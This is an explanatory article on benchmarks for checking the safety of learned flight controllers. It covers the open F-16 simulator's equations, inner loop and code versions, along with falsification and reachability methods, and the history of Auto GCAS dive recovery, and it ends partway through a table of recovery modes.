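# Benchmark systems for safety verification of learned flight controllers

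## What a flight-control benchmark consists of

A flight-control benchmark is a published test case for methods that check whether an automatic controller flies an aircraft safely. It is usually publicly available code containing equations for the aircraft, a controller to fly it, and an exact definition of failure. Researchers run their tools on the same case and compare results. Many recent benchmarks have a learned controller, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Nobody can tell what a trained network will do in a steep dive by reading its weights, so researchers need other ways to check it.

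### How an aircraft is controlled

A conventional aircraft has a throttle and three kinds of movable control surface. The elevator, on the tail, pitches the nose up or down. The ailerons, on the wings, roll the aircraft, and the rudder swings the nose left or right. In an old light aircraft, the pilot's stick pulls on these surfaces through cables. In a modern fighter, the stick only sends commands to a computer, which moves the surfaces. This is called fly-by-wire. Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* that the F-16 benefits from fly-by-wire because its designers made it slightly unstable so that it would turn better. Without constant correction, it can start to oscillate more and more widely.

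The fast program that makes those corrections is the inner loop. It receives a few commands, chiefly how hard to pull and how fast to roll, and works out where each surface should be. The outer loop above it is slower and chooses those commands to carry out a manoeuvre, such as holding an altitude or turning back from a boundary. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this layering on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. The paper's program outputs a pull command and a roll-rate command, which lower layers of the aircraft's software turn into deflections of the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

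"How hard to pull" has a precise measure, the load factor: the lift of the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. In steady level flight it is 1, or "1 g". For the bottom of a wings-level pull-up, Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a chapter of a university textbook, gives

n = V²/(gR) + 1

where V is the airspeed, g the acceleration of gravity and R the radius of the arc. An aircraft that leaves a dive at 560 feet per second along an arc of about 2,400 feet radius therefore puts 5 g on its wings and on its pilot. Pushing the nose down lowers the load factor, and below zero the pilot hangs in the straps.

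Load factor limits allow more positive g than negative. The owner of a small non-aerobatic aircraft, writing in EAA's *Stay Inspired*, reports limits of −1.5 and +3.8, and Heidlauf and colleagues use −2 and +9 for the F-16. An airframe that exceeds either limit may need a long inspection. Too much positive g drains blood from the pilot's brain, which dims vision and then causes unconsciousness. Strong negative g forces blood into the head and eyes, so F-16 pilots who want to lose height prefer to roll upside down and pull back on the stick.

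A neural network can take over different parts of this chain. It can replace only the outer loop, which is the more cautious design because a conventional inner loop still keeps the aircraft stable under any reasonable command from the network. It can also replace both loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a quadrotor benchmark in which the network updates the vehicle's control inputs directly, ten times a second, and has to bring it to a set altitude and keep it there. Some other networks only advise a pilot to climb or descend, and others estimate the aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image.

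### The four parts, on one example

Every flight-control benchmark has a plant, a controller, an initial set and a requirement. The plant is the system being controlled, here the aircraft and its equations of motion. The initial set is the range of starting states that the check must cover. The requirement is a pass-or-fail condition on a whole flight. Papers differ in their notation and in how finely they divide these parts. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural feedback systems, defines each benchmark as a list of eleven items, including the controller, the initial set, the time step, the number of steps, a region to reach and a region to avoid.

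Heidlauf and colleagues' benchmark has three difficulty levels. In the middle one, a controller must bring an F-16 to a given altitude and hold it there while keeping the load factor between −2 and 9 g. The aircraft flies straight, with no roll or yaw, and is modeled with seven variables. In one version it starts at 560 feet per second and an altitude between 550 and 560 feet, with a target of 500 feet. Harder versions start it further from the target or also vary the initial pitch rate and angle of attack.

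That requirement is too weak on its own, because a controller that ignored its target and flew level at 1 g forever would pass. A sensible benchmark therefore also requires the controller to reach its target. Heidlauf and colleagues, for example, require their engine controller to get within 5% of the desired speed inside 60 seconds.

A smaller plant shows how a failure comes about. For flight with the wings level, Singletary and colleagues use three equations:

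dH/dt = V sin θ

dθ/dt = (g/V)(N − cos θ)

dN/dt = (u − N)/τ

Here H is altitude, θ the angle of the nose above the horizon, N the load factor and u the load factor that the outer loop commands. The last equation stands in for the whole inner loop: the actual load factor chases the commanded one, with a lag set by the time constant τ. They also sketch a controller that holds an altitude H*, which for level wings comes to

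u = 1 + K(H* − H) − K′θ

The first term, 1, supports the aircraft's weight, the middle term steers towards the target, and the last term damps the motion. Suppose K is 0.05 g per foot. An aircraft in level flight 40 feet above its target gets a command of −1 g, which is allowed. At 100 feet above, the command is −4 g. The load factor starts to fall from 1 towards −4, and if the command has barely changed by then, it passes −2 after about 0.9τ. With these numbers, a violation is possible if the aircraft starts more than 60 feet above its target. The F-16 version can fail in the same way. In the violation that Heidlauf and colleagues plot, the load factor drops below −2 half a second into the flight, and they attribute such failures to too large a gap between the initial and target altitudes.

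The obvious fix is to clamp the command u to between −2 and 9. In the three-equation plant, this provably keeps N within those limits on every flight that starts within them. If N reaches 9, then dN/dt = (u − 9)/τ is zero or negative, so N cannot rise further, and the same reasoning applies at −2. But when Singletary and colleagues clamped the command on a real aircraft, the VISTA, to between 0.2 and 4 g, the measured load factor still overshot by fractions of a g.

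The clamp does not guarantee that the aircraft settles at its target altitude. If a neural network replaces the formula for u, one can ask whether its output stays between −2 and 9 for every input in some range. This is an open-loop question because it concerns only the network, though in this small plant a yes also establishes that the g requirement is met. Whether the aircraft reaches 500 feet and stays there is a closed-loop question, which cannot be answered by studying the network alone. Each command changes the aircraft's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input, so a small error can shrink or grow with each cycle.

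### Four kinds of answer

Researchers can use a benchmark for falsification, which means searching for a flight that fails the requirement. In practice, this is a guided search with a simulator. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, note that most tools score each simulated flight by how close it came to breaking the requirement, then use the score to choose which flight to simulate next. In the altitude example, this score, or robustness value, could be the smallest gap between the load factor and either limit during the flight, with a negative value if a limit is broken. One failing flight refutes the claim that the controller always meets its requirement, but a search that finds none does not prove it.

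The opposite result is a proof that no start in the initial set leads to failure. Most tools compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach, then check that this set contains no forbidden states. They can rarely compute the reachable set exactly, so they compute a larger one. If the larger set includes a forbidden state, the controller may be unsafe, or the closed loop may never actually reach that state. *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, by Abate, Althoff and colleagues, therefore lists three possible verdicts: satisfied, violated and unknown. "Unknown" is common. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues report simulations that look stable, while the set computed by one tool, CORA, grows too large to be useful.

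If gusts or sensor noise can be arbitrarily bad, some sequence of them will probably bring down any aircraft, so it is more useful to measure how often the aircraft fails than whether it can fail. The result is either a probability of failure or a check that this probability stays below a threshold. Both require a probability distribution over starting states and disturbances, and both are only as good as that distribution. Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat the search for the most likely failure as a separate task, which makes sense because an engineer will usually want to fix a plausible crash before a very unlikely one.

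A guard changes the system instead of evaluating it. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches an untrusted controller during flight and overrides it when safety requires. In tests in September 2024, Singletary and colleagues set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet for the VISTA, and had the pilot try to fly through both. As the aircraft neared a limit, their guard blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, and the aircraft stayed within the limits. The pilot was human, but the same guard could monitor and override a learned controller. With a guard in place, much of the burden of proof shifts from the network to the guard, which is normally far simpler. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers all four approaches.

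### Why thousands of passed simulations are not a proof

Each simulation follows the flight from one starting state. An initial set such as "between 550 and 560 feet" contains infinitely many starting states, so any finite number of simulations leaves gaps between them. Computing time grows quickly as the grid of starting states gets finer or includes more variables. Ten values for each of the seven variables in the altitude example make ten million flights, which a computer running a thousand a second would finish in under three hours. The full F-16 model has 16 variables, and the same grid would take over 300,000 years. Most published cases vary only a few variables, so a fairly dense grid is often practical, but it still leaves gaps.

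Samples could prove a controller safe if one also knew how much the outcome can change between two neighbouring starting states. Heidlauf and colleagues make roughly this point when they write that sampling is likely insufficient "without further reasoning". Such a bound is hard to get for a flight controller because an outer loop often switches between modes, and two almost identical flights can switch at different moments and then diverge. Neural networks can also be sensitive to small changes in input. Sasaki and colleagues cite the finding by Szegedy and others that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a well-trained network misclassify it.

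Random testing supports a statistical claim, but a weaker one than people tend to assume. A controller that fails on one flight in 3,300 has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 10,000 random tests without a failure.

Even a failing simulation should be checked, because the simulator's small time steps and rounding introduce errors. When a random simulation in CORA breaks a requirement, its developers recompute that simulation with guaranteed error bounds before reporting a violation.

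### Why the benchmarks are open

Researchers proved properties of aircraft long before these benchmarks existed, but they used very simple models. Heidlauf and colleagues observe that earlier work often treated aircraft as point masses or had them follow Dubins paths. A Dubins path is the shortest route for a point that moves forwards and cannot turn more tightly than a fixed radius, and it consists of arcs and straight lines. Such models are reasonable for checking whether two aircraft on crossing courses keep their distance, but they are of little help in deciding whether a fighter can pull out of a dive, because they leave out the elevator, stall and the lag between command and response.

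More realistic models existed inside companies and air forces, which do not publish operational flight code. Heidlauf and colleagues, three of whom worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, built their F-16 model from textbook aerodynamics and state that its recovery logic is unrelated to the system on real aircraft. The shortage extends well beyond aviation. Abate and colleagues write that industrial benchmarks are "hard to come by", and that those they get tend to be either far too hard or too easy to tell tools apart. An open model is somewhat less realistic, but anyone can rerun its results and check them for mistakes.

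Two yearly competitions keep such test cases in use. ARCH-COMP, which began in 2017, is part of a workshop on verifying systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. In this self-described friendly competition, participants choose the problems together and tune their own tools for each one, so the results show what a tool can do when experts use it. One group covers falsification, and its models include the F-16. Another covers closed loops with neural-network controllers, and had four tools and twelve benchmarks in 2026.

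VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, deals with networks in open loop. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a single problem as a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. The organisers run every tool, and a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

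## How the open F-16 simulator computes a flight

The F-16 simulator that Heidlauf and colleagues released is built around a single function. It takes the aircraft's current state and a command from the outer loop, and returns the rate at which each part of the state is changing. A numerical integrator calls the function, moves the state ahead by a fraction of a second, and calls it again. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a 15-second flight needs at least 1,500 calls.

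The function's data come from wind-tunnel measurements that NASA published in the late 1970s. Pine Tree Labs' *Subsonic F-16*, a tutorial for a simulation library, describes them as still among the more comprehensive public data on a high-performance military aircraft. According to Garza and Morelli's *A Collection of Nonlinear Aircraft Simulations in MATLAB* (2003), the measurements were made in low-speed tests on a 16% scale model with its landing gear up and nothing hanging under its wings. Stevens and Lewis created a simulation from a slightly simplified version of the data in their textbook, and Heidlauf and colleagues built on that simulation.

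### The sixteen variables

Thirteen of the variables describe the aircraft and its engine. The other three belong to the inner loop.

| Variables | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V, α, β | Airspeed, angle of attack, angle of sideslip |
| φ, θ, ψ | Roll, pitch and yaw angles |
| P, Q, R | Roll, pitch and yaw rates |
| pN, pE, H | Distance north, distance east, altitude |
| pow | Engine power, in percent |
| Three integrators | Accumulated error in pull, roll rate and sideways motion |

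An aircraft rarely flies exactly in the direction its nose points. The angle of attack α is the angle between the nose and the oncoming air as seen from the side, and the wing's lift depends mainly on it. The sideslip β is the same kind of angle seen from above. The controller also keeps running totals, called integrators. A verification tool has to track them like any other variable because the control surfaces' positions depend on them.

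The model has a flat Earth and no wind. The flat Earth causes little error over short flights. NASA's *Atmospheric Case 13.3*, a reference flight for comparing simulators, has an F-16 change course for 30 seconds over a rotating, ellipsoidal Earth. At the aircraft's speed of 566 feet per second, the ground curves away by only about 7 feet in that time. *SimuPy Flight Vehicle Toolkit* (Margolis and Lyons, 2022) describes an open NASA package that implements a series of such cases, from a falling sphere to a manoeuvring F-16.

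### The inner loop

The outer loop passes down four numbers:

- Nz, the load factor minus 1, which is 0 in level flight.
- ps = P cos α + R sin α, the roll rate about the direction of flight.
- Ny + R, sideways acceleration plus yaw rate. All standard manoeuvres hold this at zero, because pilots dislike it.
- The throttle setting, which goes to the engine without any feedback.

The offset of 1 in Nz is easy to miss. *Adaptation of F16 model*, a copy of Stanley Bak's Python version of the simulator in a University of Illinois repository, includes a checker that compares Nz directly with the limits the user enters. If the published limits of −2 and 9 g are meant as load factors, entering them unchanged tests for load factors between −1 and 10. The same code stops with an error if an outer loop commands an Nz outside the range −1 to 6, so anyone who plugs in a neural network has to clamp its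 output first.

To design the inner loop, Heidlauf and colleagues started from a trim point, a steady flight condition in which all forces and moments cancel. In the Python code this is level flight at 502 feet per second and 1,000 feet, with an angle of attack of 2.2°, the elevator at −0.75° and the throttle at 14%. Close to that point a linear model is a good stand-in for the full equations:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

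Here x and u are the deviations of the state and the control surfaces from their trim values, and the matrices A and B hold the slopes of the full equations at the trim point. A linear-quadratic regulator is the feedback rule u = −Kx whose gains K minimise

∫ (xᵀW₁x + uᵀW₂u) dt

The weights W₁ penalise deviations from trim and the weights W₂ penalise movement of the control surfaces, so the designer can choose between a faster response and gentler control. Heidlauf and colleagues designed separate regulators for pitch and for roll and yaw because the two kinds of motion barely affect each other near trim. They tuned both to a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, which means the loop can follow commands that vary at up to about 1.6 cycles per second, as F-16 pilots typically expect.

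The pitch regulator comes down to one line. With the gains in the Python code, the elevator angle in degrees is

δe = −0.75 + 156.9(α − 0.0389) + 31.0Q + 38.7E

where α is in radians, Q is in radians per second, and E is the integrator, the accumulated difference between the actual and the commanded Nz. A positive elevator angle pushes the nose down. If the angle of attack is above its trim value or the nose is rising, the second and third terms push it back. If the aircraft has been pulling less than the outer loop asked for, E is negative and the elevator raises the nose. Because E keeps growing until the error is gone, the aircraft ends up at the commanded load factor even when the linear model is somewhat wrong. The roll and yaw regulator works in the same way, with five gains each for the ailerons and the rudder.

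These gains suit one speed and altitude. The force on a control surface grows with the square of airspeed, so at 1,000 feet per second a degree of elevator turns the aircraft about four times as hard as at the trim speed, but the gains stay the same. Engineers usually handle this with gain scheduling, in which they repeat the design at many speeds and altitudes and interpolate between the gains in flight. Heidlauf and colleagues left gain scheduling out to keep the benchmark simple.

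The code also lets the integrators grow without limit. At low speed the wing may be unable to produce the commanded load factor. The accumulated error E then keeps growing after the elevator reaches its 25° stop, and the controller responds slowly when the command changes. Control engineers call this windup, and a falsification tool could well find failures caused by it.

### One time step, with numbers

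Suppose the aircraft is in its trim condition and the outer loop suddenly commands Nz = 4, a 5 g pull-up.

The inner loop runs first. The angle of attack is still at its trim value, and Q and E are zero, so the formula initially leaves the elevator at −0.75° despite the new command.

Next come the air and the aerodynamic coefficients. The air density ρ at 1,000 feet and the airspeed give the dynamic pressure q̄ = ½ρV², here 291 pounds per square foot. Six coefficients then describe how the air pushes on the aircraft: Cx, Cy and Cz for the forces along the nose, the right wing and the floor, and Cl, Cm and Cn for the moments in roll, pitch and yaw. Each is a sum of several measured effects. The pitching moment, for example, is

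Cm = Cm0(α, δe) + Cmq(α)·c̄Q/(2V) + Cz(xref − xcg)

The first term is a table of values for steady flight. The second is damping, which resists pitching, where c̄ is the average width of the wing from front to back. The third corrects for a centre of gravity away from the reference point. In this example, only the first term matters. The table has an entry for every 5° of angle of attack and every 12° of elevator, and the four entries around the current state are −0.009, −0.005, 0.107 and 0.110. Interpolating between them gives a pitching moment that is zero to five decimal places, as it should be at a trim point.

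The coefficients and the engine thrust T then go into Newton's second law. With u, v and w for the speeds along the nose, the right wing and the floor,

du/dt = Rv − Qw − g sin θ + (q̄S·Cx + T)/m

dv/dt = Pw − Ru + g cos θ sin φ + q̄S·Cy/m

dw/dt = Qu − Pv + g cos θ cos φ + q̄S·Cz/m

where S is the wing area of 300 square feet and m the mass. The products such as Rv appear because the axes turn with the aircraft. In the example the air pushes up with 20,480 pounds, almost exactly the aircraft's weight, and about 2,070 pounds of thrust cancel the drag and the small backward pull of gravity on a slightly raised nose. The code converts the results into rates of change for V, α and β, which real aircraft can measure directly.

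Rotation follows a similar set of equations:

dP/dt = (c₁R + c₂P + c₄h)Q + q̄Sb(c₃Cl + c₄Cn)

dQ/dt = (c₅P − c₇h)R − c₆(P² − R²) + c₇q̄Sc̄·Cm

dR/dt = (c₈P − c₂R + c₉h)Q + q̄Sb(c₄Cl + c₉Cn)

The constants c₁ to c₉ depend on how the aircraft's mass is distributed, b is the wingspan, and h is the angular momentum of the spinning engine, which makes the aircraft yaw slightly when it pitches. The remaining equations turn these rates into angles and the speeds into a position. For pitch and altitude they are

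dθ/dt = Q cos φ − R sin φ

dH/dt = u sin θ − v cos θ sin φ − w cos θ cos φ

At the trim point nearly all these rates are zero. The aircraft moves forward at 502 feet per second, and E changes at −4 per second because Nz is 4 below its command. Euler's method, the simplest integration method, adds 0.01 times the rates to the old state to get the new one. After the first step the aircraft has moved 5 feet forward and E is −0.04.

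In the second step the elevator moves to −2.3°. The pitching moment coefficient becomes 0.015 and the nose starts to accelerate upwards at 15° per second squared. Lift briefly drops by 5% of the aircraft's weight, because the tail has to push down to raise the nose. The code computes Nz at the pilot's seat, 15 feet ahead of the centre of gravity. There the upward acceleration of the nose outweighs the lost lift, so Nz rises to 0.07. Over the next steps the angle of attack grows, lift increases and the aircraft starts to pull up.

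The elevator moved 1.55° in a hundredth of a second, or 155° per second. The model allows this because it has no actuators, so each surface moves instantly to the position the inner loop commands. TensorAeroSpace's *f16 nonlinear angular*, another open F-16 model, limits the elevator to 60° per second and gives it a lag. Any sudden increase of more than about 1.5 g in the command makes the benchmark's elevator initially exceed that limit.

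### Tables or polynomials

The simulator has two versions of the aerodynamics. The Stevens version, which the example used, interpolates linearly between some 740 table entries. The Morelli version replaces the tables with polynomials that have 110 coefficients in total. Morelli, in *Global Nonlinear Parametric Modeling with Application to F-16 Aerodynamics*, built them from the same wind-tunnel data. To decide which terms to keep, Morelli minimised a predicted squared error,

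PSE = J/N + σ²n/N

where J is the sum of squared errors over N data points, n the number of terms and σ² the variance of the data. An extra term has to reduce the misfit by more than it adds to the penalty.

Morelli compared the two versions in one simulated manoeuvre at an angle of attack of 10°, using rudder and aileron movements from flight-test records, and they stayed within 10% of each other. They differ more at the inner loop's trim point, where the polynomials give 23% more lift than the tables and a nose-down moment equivalent to about one degree of elevator. The inner loop corrects for both, so the two versions may still fly similarly, but a recovery that clears the ground by a few feet in one could fail in the other.

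The tables and the polynomial differ widely outside the measured range. The data end at an angle of attack of 45°, where both versions put Cz near −2.25. At 60° the tables extrapolate to −2.17 and the polynomial gives −0.99, and no measurements support either value. The lines in the Python code that would keep the polynomial's inputs within range are commented out. A tool searching for failures can easily reach such angles. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, therefore stop a simulated flight when the angle of attack leaves the range from −10° to 45° or the sideslip exceeds 30°.

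The wind-tunnel data also cover only speeds below about Mach 0.6, and the thrust tables end at Mach 1. Yet some of the benchmark's engine test cases specify 2,200 feet per second at 20,000 feet, which is about Mach 2.1.

The polynomial option in *Adaptation of F16 model* also departs from Morelli's paper. Morelli's polynomials already include damping, but the code also adds the damping table from the Stevens version, which roughly doubles the resistance to pitching. Three coefficients lost a digit in copying: −5.159153 became −5.19153, −0.1058583 became −0.105853, and −0.04073901 became −0.0407391. The doubled damping is more serious than these typing errors, which change the values by less than 1%. A paper that reports results for "the Morelli model" should state which code produced them.

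### Where the equations bend and jump

The simulator's equations have bends, where the slope changes abruptly, and a few jumps, where the value changes abruptly. The equations are not smooth, because they have no well-defined slope at these points.

Most of the abrupt changes in slope in the simulator's equations come from the aerodynamic tables, because linear interpolation changes slope at every table entry. Within the measured range, the grids for angle of attack, elevator and sideslip divide the aerodynamics into 528 cells, each with its own formula. The stops on the control surfaces add more abrupt changes.

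The engine model has both a bend and a jump. The bend is where the afterburner starts, which is at 77% throttle in the Python code and in Garza and Morelli's equations, though Heidlauf and colleagues put it at 70%. Above 77%, the commanded power rises more than three times as steeply with the throttle. The inner loop adds the trim setting of 14% to the throttle command it receives, so an outer loop turns on the afterburner by commanding more than 63%. The jump is in how fast the engine responds. If the commanded power is 80%, the actual power climbs at 10 percentage points per second just before it reaches 50%, and at 150 just after.

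The atmosphere model also has a small temperature jump. Air temperature falls steadily with altitude up to the stratosphere, where it becomes roughly constant. The code's formula for the falling temperature gives 391.3 degrees Rankine (Fahrenheit degrees counted from absolute zero) at 35,000 feet, where the code switches to a constant 390. The jump changes the Mach number by less than 0.2%, and dive recoveries start far below that altitude.

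This doesn't affect ordinary simulation much, though an integrator that adapts its step size will slow down at each crease. It is a bigger problem for tools that compute reachable sets. These tools propagate a whole set of states through the equations at once, and many approximate the equations with a polynomial and bound the error using derivatives. A set that straddles a crease has no single derivative, so the tool must either split the set or accept a looser bound. A set covering angles of attack from 2° to 12° and elevator angles from −5° to 5° touches six cells of the pitching-moment table alone, and the number multiplies as the set grows in other dimensions. Many tools also require the equations as explicit formulas, so they can't accept a program that rounds a number and uses it to pick a table entry.

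The Morelli version exists partly because polynomials have smooth derivatives of any order, as Morelli points out. The Python version is still not smooth, because it still uses a damping table with kinks and an engine model with jumps. Anyone attempting a proof would have to remove the table and treat the engine's regimes as separate modes.

The yaw equation has a worse problem:

dψ/dt = (Q sin φ + R cos φ)/cos θ

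When the aircraft points straight down, cos θ is zero and the rate is undefined. The roll equation has the same problem, which comes from describing the aircraft's orientation with three angles, not from its motion. Garza and Morelli skip from 89.99° to 90.01° to avoid it, but the Python code does not. A single simulation will almost never hit exactly 90°, but one of the benchmark's initial sets spans pitch angles from −108° to −72°, so a tool that handles the whole set at once has to divide by a range containing zero. Describing the orientation with four numbers (a quaternion) would avoid this.

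### The versions of the code

The original MATLAB code remains public. In *AeroBenchVV*, Heidlauf labels the 2018 version release 1.0.0 and warns that later changes may break work that depends on it. The newer version runs in Simulink, MATLAB's block-diagram environment, and was approved for public release in 2020. The two versions can produce different flights. The Python code has a switch, off by default, that copies the newer MATLAB version. When on, it feeds the roll and yaw integrators angular accelerations instead of angular rates.

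Controllers are easiest to swap in Bak's Python version. An outer loop is a small class with a method that takes the state and returns the four command numbers, and the method can use a neural network as easily as a formula. Other tools can call the whole simulator as a black box. For example, Sayan Mitra's script for flying between waypoints imports the simulator's run function alongside components of a verification library.

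The C++ version was written for speed. Lew reports in *f16-flight-dynamics* that it simulates two minutes of a ground-collision scenario in 0.62 seconds, about eight times faster than the Python-based framework in the comparison. If computing time grows in proportion to flight time, one processor core could run over 45,000 15-second flights an hour, which is important for random testing. The C++ code can replace the Python model without changes to the rest of a program. Its page still lists proper testing as work to be done, so it would be prudent to check any failure found with it by rerunning the flight in the Python version.

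The slower framework in that comparison, Galois' Control Systems Analysis Framework (CSAF), splits the aircraft, inner loop and outer loop into separate components that exchange messages. Passing these messages is probably part of the reason it is slower. A component can be a Python program, a C program or a piece of external hardware, so the same test can run first on a prototype controller and later on the code or device that would fly. DARPA, the US defence research agency, supported the project that produced CSAF. Lew contributed to both frameworks.

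MIT-REALM's *jax-f16* is a version of the model written in JAX, a Python library that differentiates programs automatically, and it installs with one command. A user can compute how the lowest altitude of a flight would change with each starting value or each weight of a neural network, then adjust them all in the direction that lowers or raises that altitude fastest. Dawson and Fan used a JAX version with a controller of about 1,800 adjustable parameters. Across several of their test problems, including drone formations and power grids, searches that used gradients typically converged faster than searches without them, which made up for a runtime two to three times as long.

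Computing gradients requires care with the code's branches. Pine Tree Labs' *Porting Legacy Code* documents another differentiable version, whose developers had to rewrite every if-statement. They also had trouble with the sideslip angle, β. Because the aircraft is symmetric left to right, the moment can be looked up for the absolute value of β and then given β's sign. This produces the correct moment but breaks differentiation at β = 0, the value in straight flight. While checking their port against worked examples from the Stevens and Lewis textbook, the developers found a sign error in the textbook's code.

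### JSBSim and X-Plane

Two general-purpose flight simulators are also used in research on learned controllers. One, JSBSim, is an open C++ program, in development since 1996, that reads each aircraft from a configuration file. According to SPEC's *748.flightdm_r* (2026), the description of a test program for measuring processor speed, JSBSim supplies the flight physics for the simulator FlightGear and an FAA-approved training simulator, and people use it to develop autopilots and train neural networks to fly. JSBSim covers far more than the benchmark does, including take-off, landing and ground contact.

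That breadth does not make its F-16 more accurate. The source notes in *jsbsim.js*, a JavaScript port, list the same NASA wind-tunnel report that the benchmark draws on, along with popular aircraft books. If a controller passes in both simulators, the second pass is weak evidence because an error in the shared data would affect both.

JSBSim suits falsification and training better than proof. Its equations are spread over a large program and its configuration files, so a reachability tool has no compact formula to work on. SPEC also warns that compiling JSBSim with imprecise mathematics can change the order of events in a flight and send the aircraft off course. The program is not thread-safe, so large test campaigns have to run many separate copies.

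X-Plane is a closed-source commercial simulator. It estimates forces from the shape of the aircraft by dividing the wings and tail into small pieces and adding up the force on each, so it can simulate designs that nobody has tested in a wind tunnel. It also draws realistic scenery, which makes it useful for testing networks that steer by camera. Researchers can run flights through an interface and record failures, but without the source code they cannot prove anything about the simulator's equations.

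## Why recovery from a dive is used as a test

The hardest task in the F-16 benchmark is to pull out of a steep dive before the aircraft hits the ground. It imitates the manoeuvre performed by Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System that the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. Heidlauf and colleagues wrote their code independently of the real system, so neither a crash nor a proof of safety in the benchmark is evidence about the safety of Auto GCAS.

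### The system on real fighters

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged fighters into the ground. From 2000 to 2013, the US military lost 29 F-16s, F/A-18s and F-22s this way, along with 23 pilots (Suplisson, 2015, *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*). On its *Auto GCAS* page, Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

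Some of these pilots have passed out in a hard turn. On average they are unconscious for 12 seconds and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Others are awake but have lost track of which way is up, or are concentrating on a target. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 pilot in 2020 who was flying on instruments in poor visibility and watching a display. The aircraft had rolled to 135°, most of the way onto its back, and was descending at about 600 miles an hour when the software took over.

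Cockpit warnings are little help to an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may respond to them wrongly. Suplisson reports that the rate of these crashes among US fighters had not changed by a statistically significant amount in 40 years, despite better training and several warning systems.

Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself, though the pilot can override it. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety margin. According to Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tested the system, the recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The system always rolls the aircraft upright, then pulls up until it is clear of the terrain. The pull is normally 5 g, but the system allows for as little as 2 g at low speeds, where the wings cannot produce 5 g.

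The system began in 1984 as a safety aid for a research F-16 that released bombs automatically from 200 feet. The first version assumed flat ground, and tests from 1991 to 1993 added a digital terrain map. A joint programme with Sweden followed in 1997 and 1998, then the money ran out. Work resumed in 2007, after the Secretary of Defense ordered the military to halve its accidents. The new programme cost about $26 million and included 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries. Its developers sorted past F-16 crashes into nine categories, flew tests of each in a real aircraft, and estimated that the system would have saved the pilot and aircraft in 98% of those crashes.

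### Why avoiding the ground comes third

Suplisson lists three design priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, avoid ground collisions. Avoiding the ground comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because a system that steers a healthy aircraft into a hillside is worse than none, and pilots will switch off one that keeps taking the controls when they don't need help.

The F-16 system's designers had to know how early a recovery could begin without interfering with the pilot. They measured this by the time left until the planned recovery would no longer clear the ground. In 1997, several test pilots triggered the recovery by hand at lower and lower altitudes and rated their anxiety after each run. The tests showed that pilots consider a recovery a nuisance if more than 1.5 seconds remain, so the system waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain. If it waits more than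 1.5 seconds beyond that point, the aircraft crashes.

The Navy also tested for needless activations when it developed a similar system for its older F/A-18s. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) reports 64 test flights, 16 of them to check that the system would not activate unnecessarily over desert and mountains.

For years, the cost of such testing kept automatic recovery off the Navy's newer F/A-18s. According to Suplisson, the programme office considered automating its warning system but could not justify the cost of verifying software that takes control away from a pilot. In 2018 the office's manager described the difficulty to Defense Daily as "how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the Navy now says the technology could have prevented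 several fatal crashes. Aviation Week has since reported that installation on these aircraft is about to begin. In a simulator, researchers can repeat tests that end in a crash as often as they like.

### Pilots and aircraft saved

The ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest official count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave these figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). An Air Force Research Laboratory article, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), gave the same numbers in June 2023, so either the system has saved nobody since then or nobody has updated the public total.

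Auto GCAS made its best-known save in May 2016. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out above Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled it level and pulled up, and it came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

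Counting a "save" requires judging what would have happened otherwise, and organisations can disagree. Popular Science reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard the alert and pulled out unaided.

### The benchmark's recovery logic

Heidlauf and colleagues wrote their recovery controller as a state machine, which is a list of modes with a rule for leaving each one.

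| Mode | What the outer loop does | When the mode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Waits | After a short time |
| Roll | Rolls towards wings level | When the wings are level |
| Pull | Pulls up at 5 g | When the nose is above the horizon |
| Hand back | Returns control to the pilot | |

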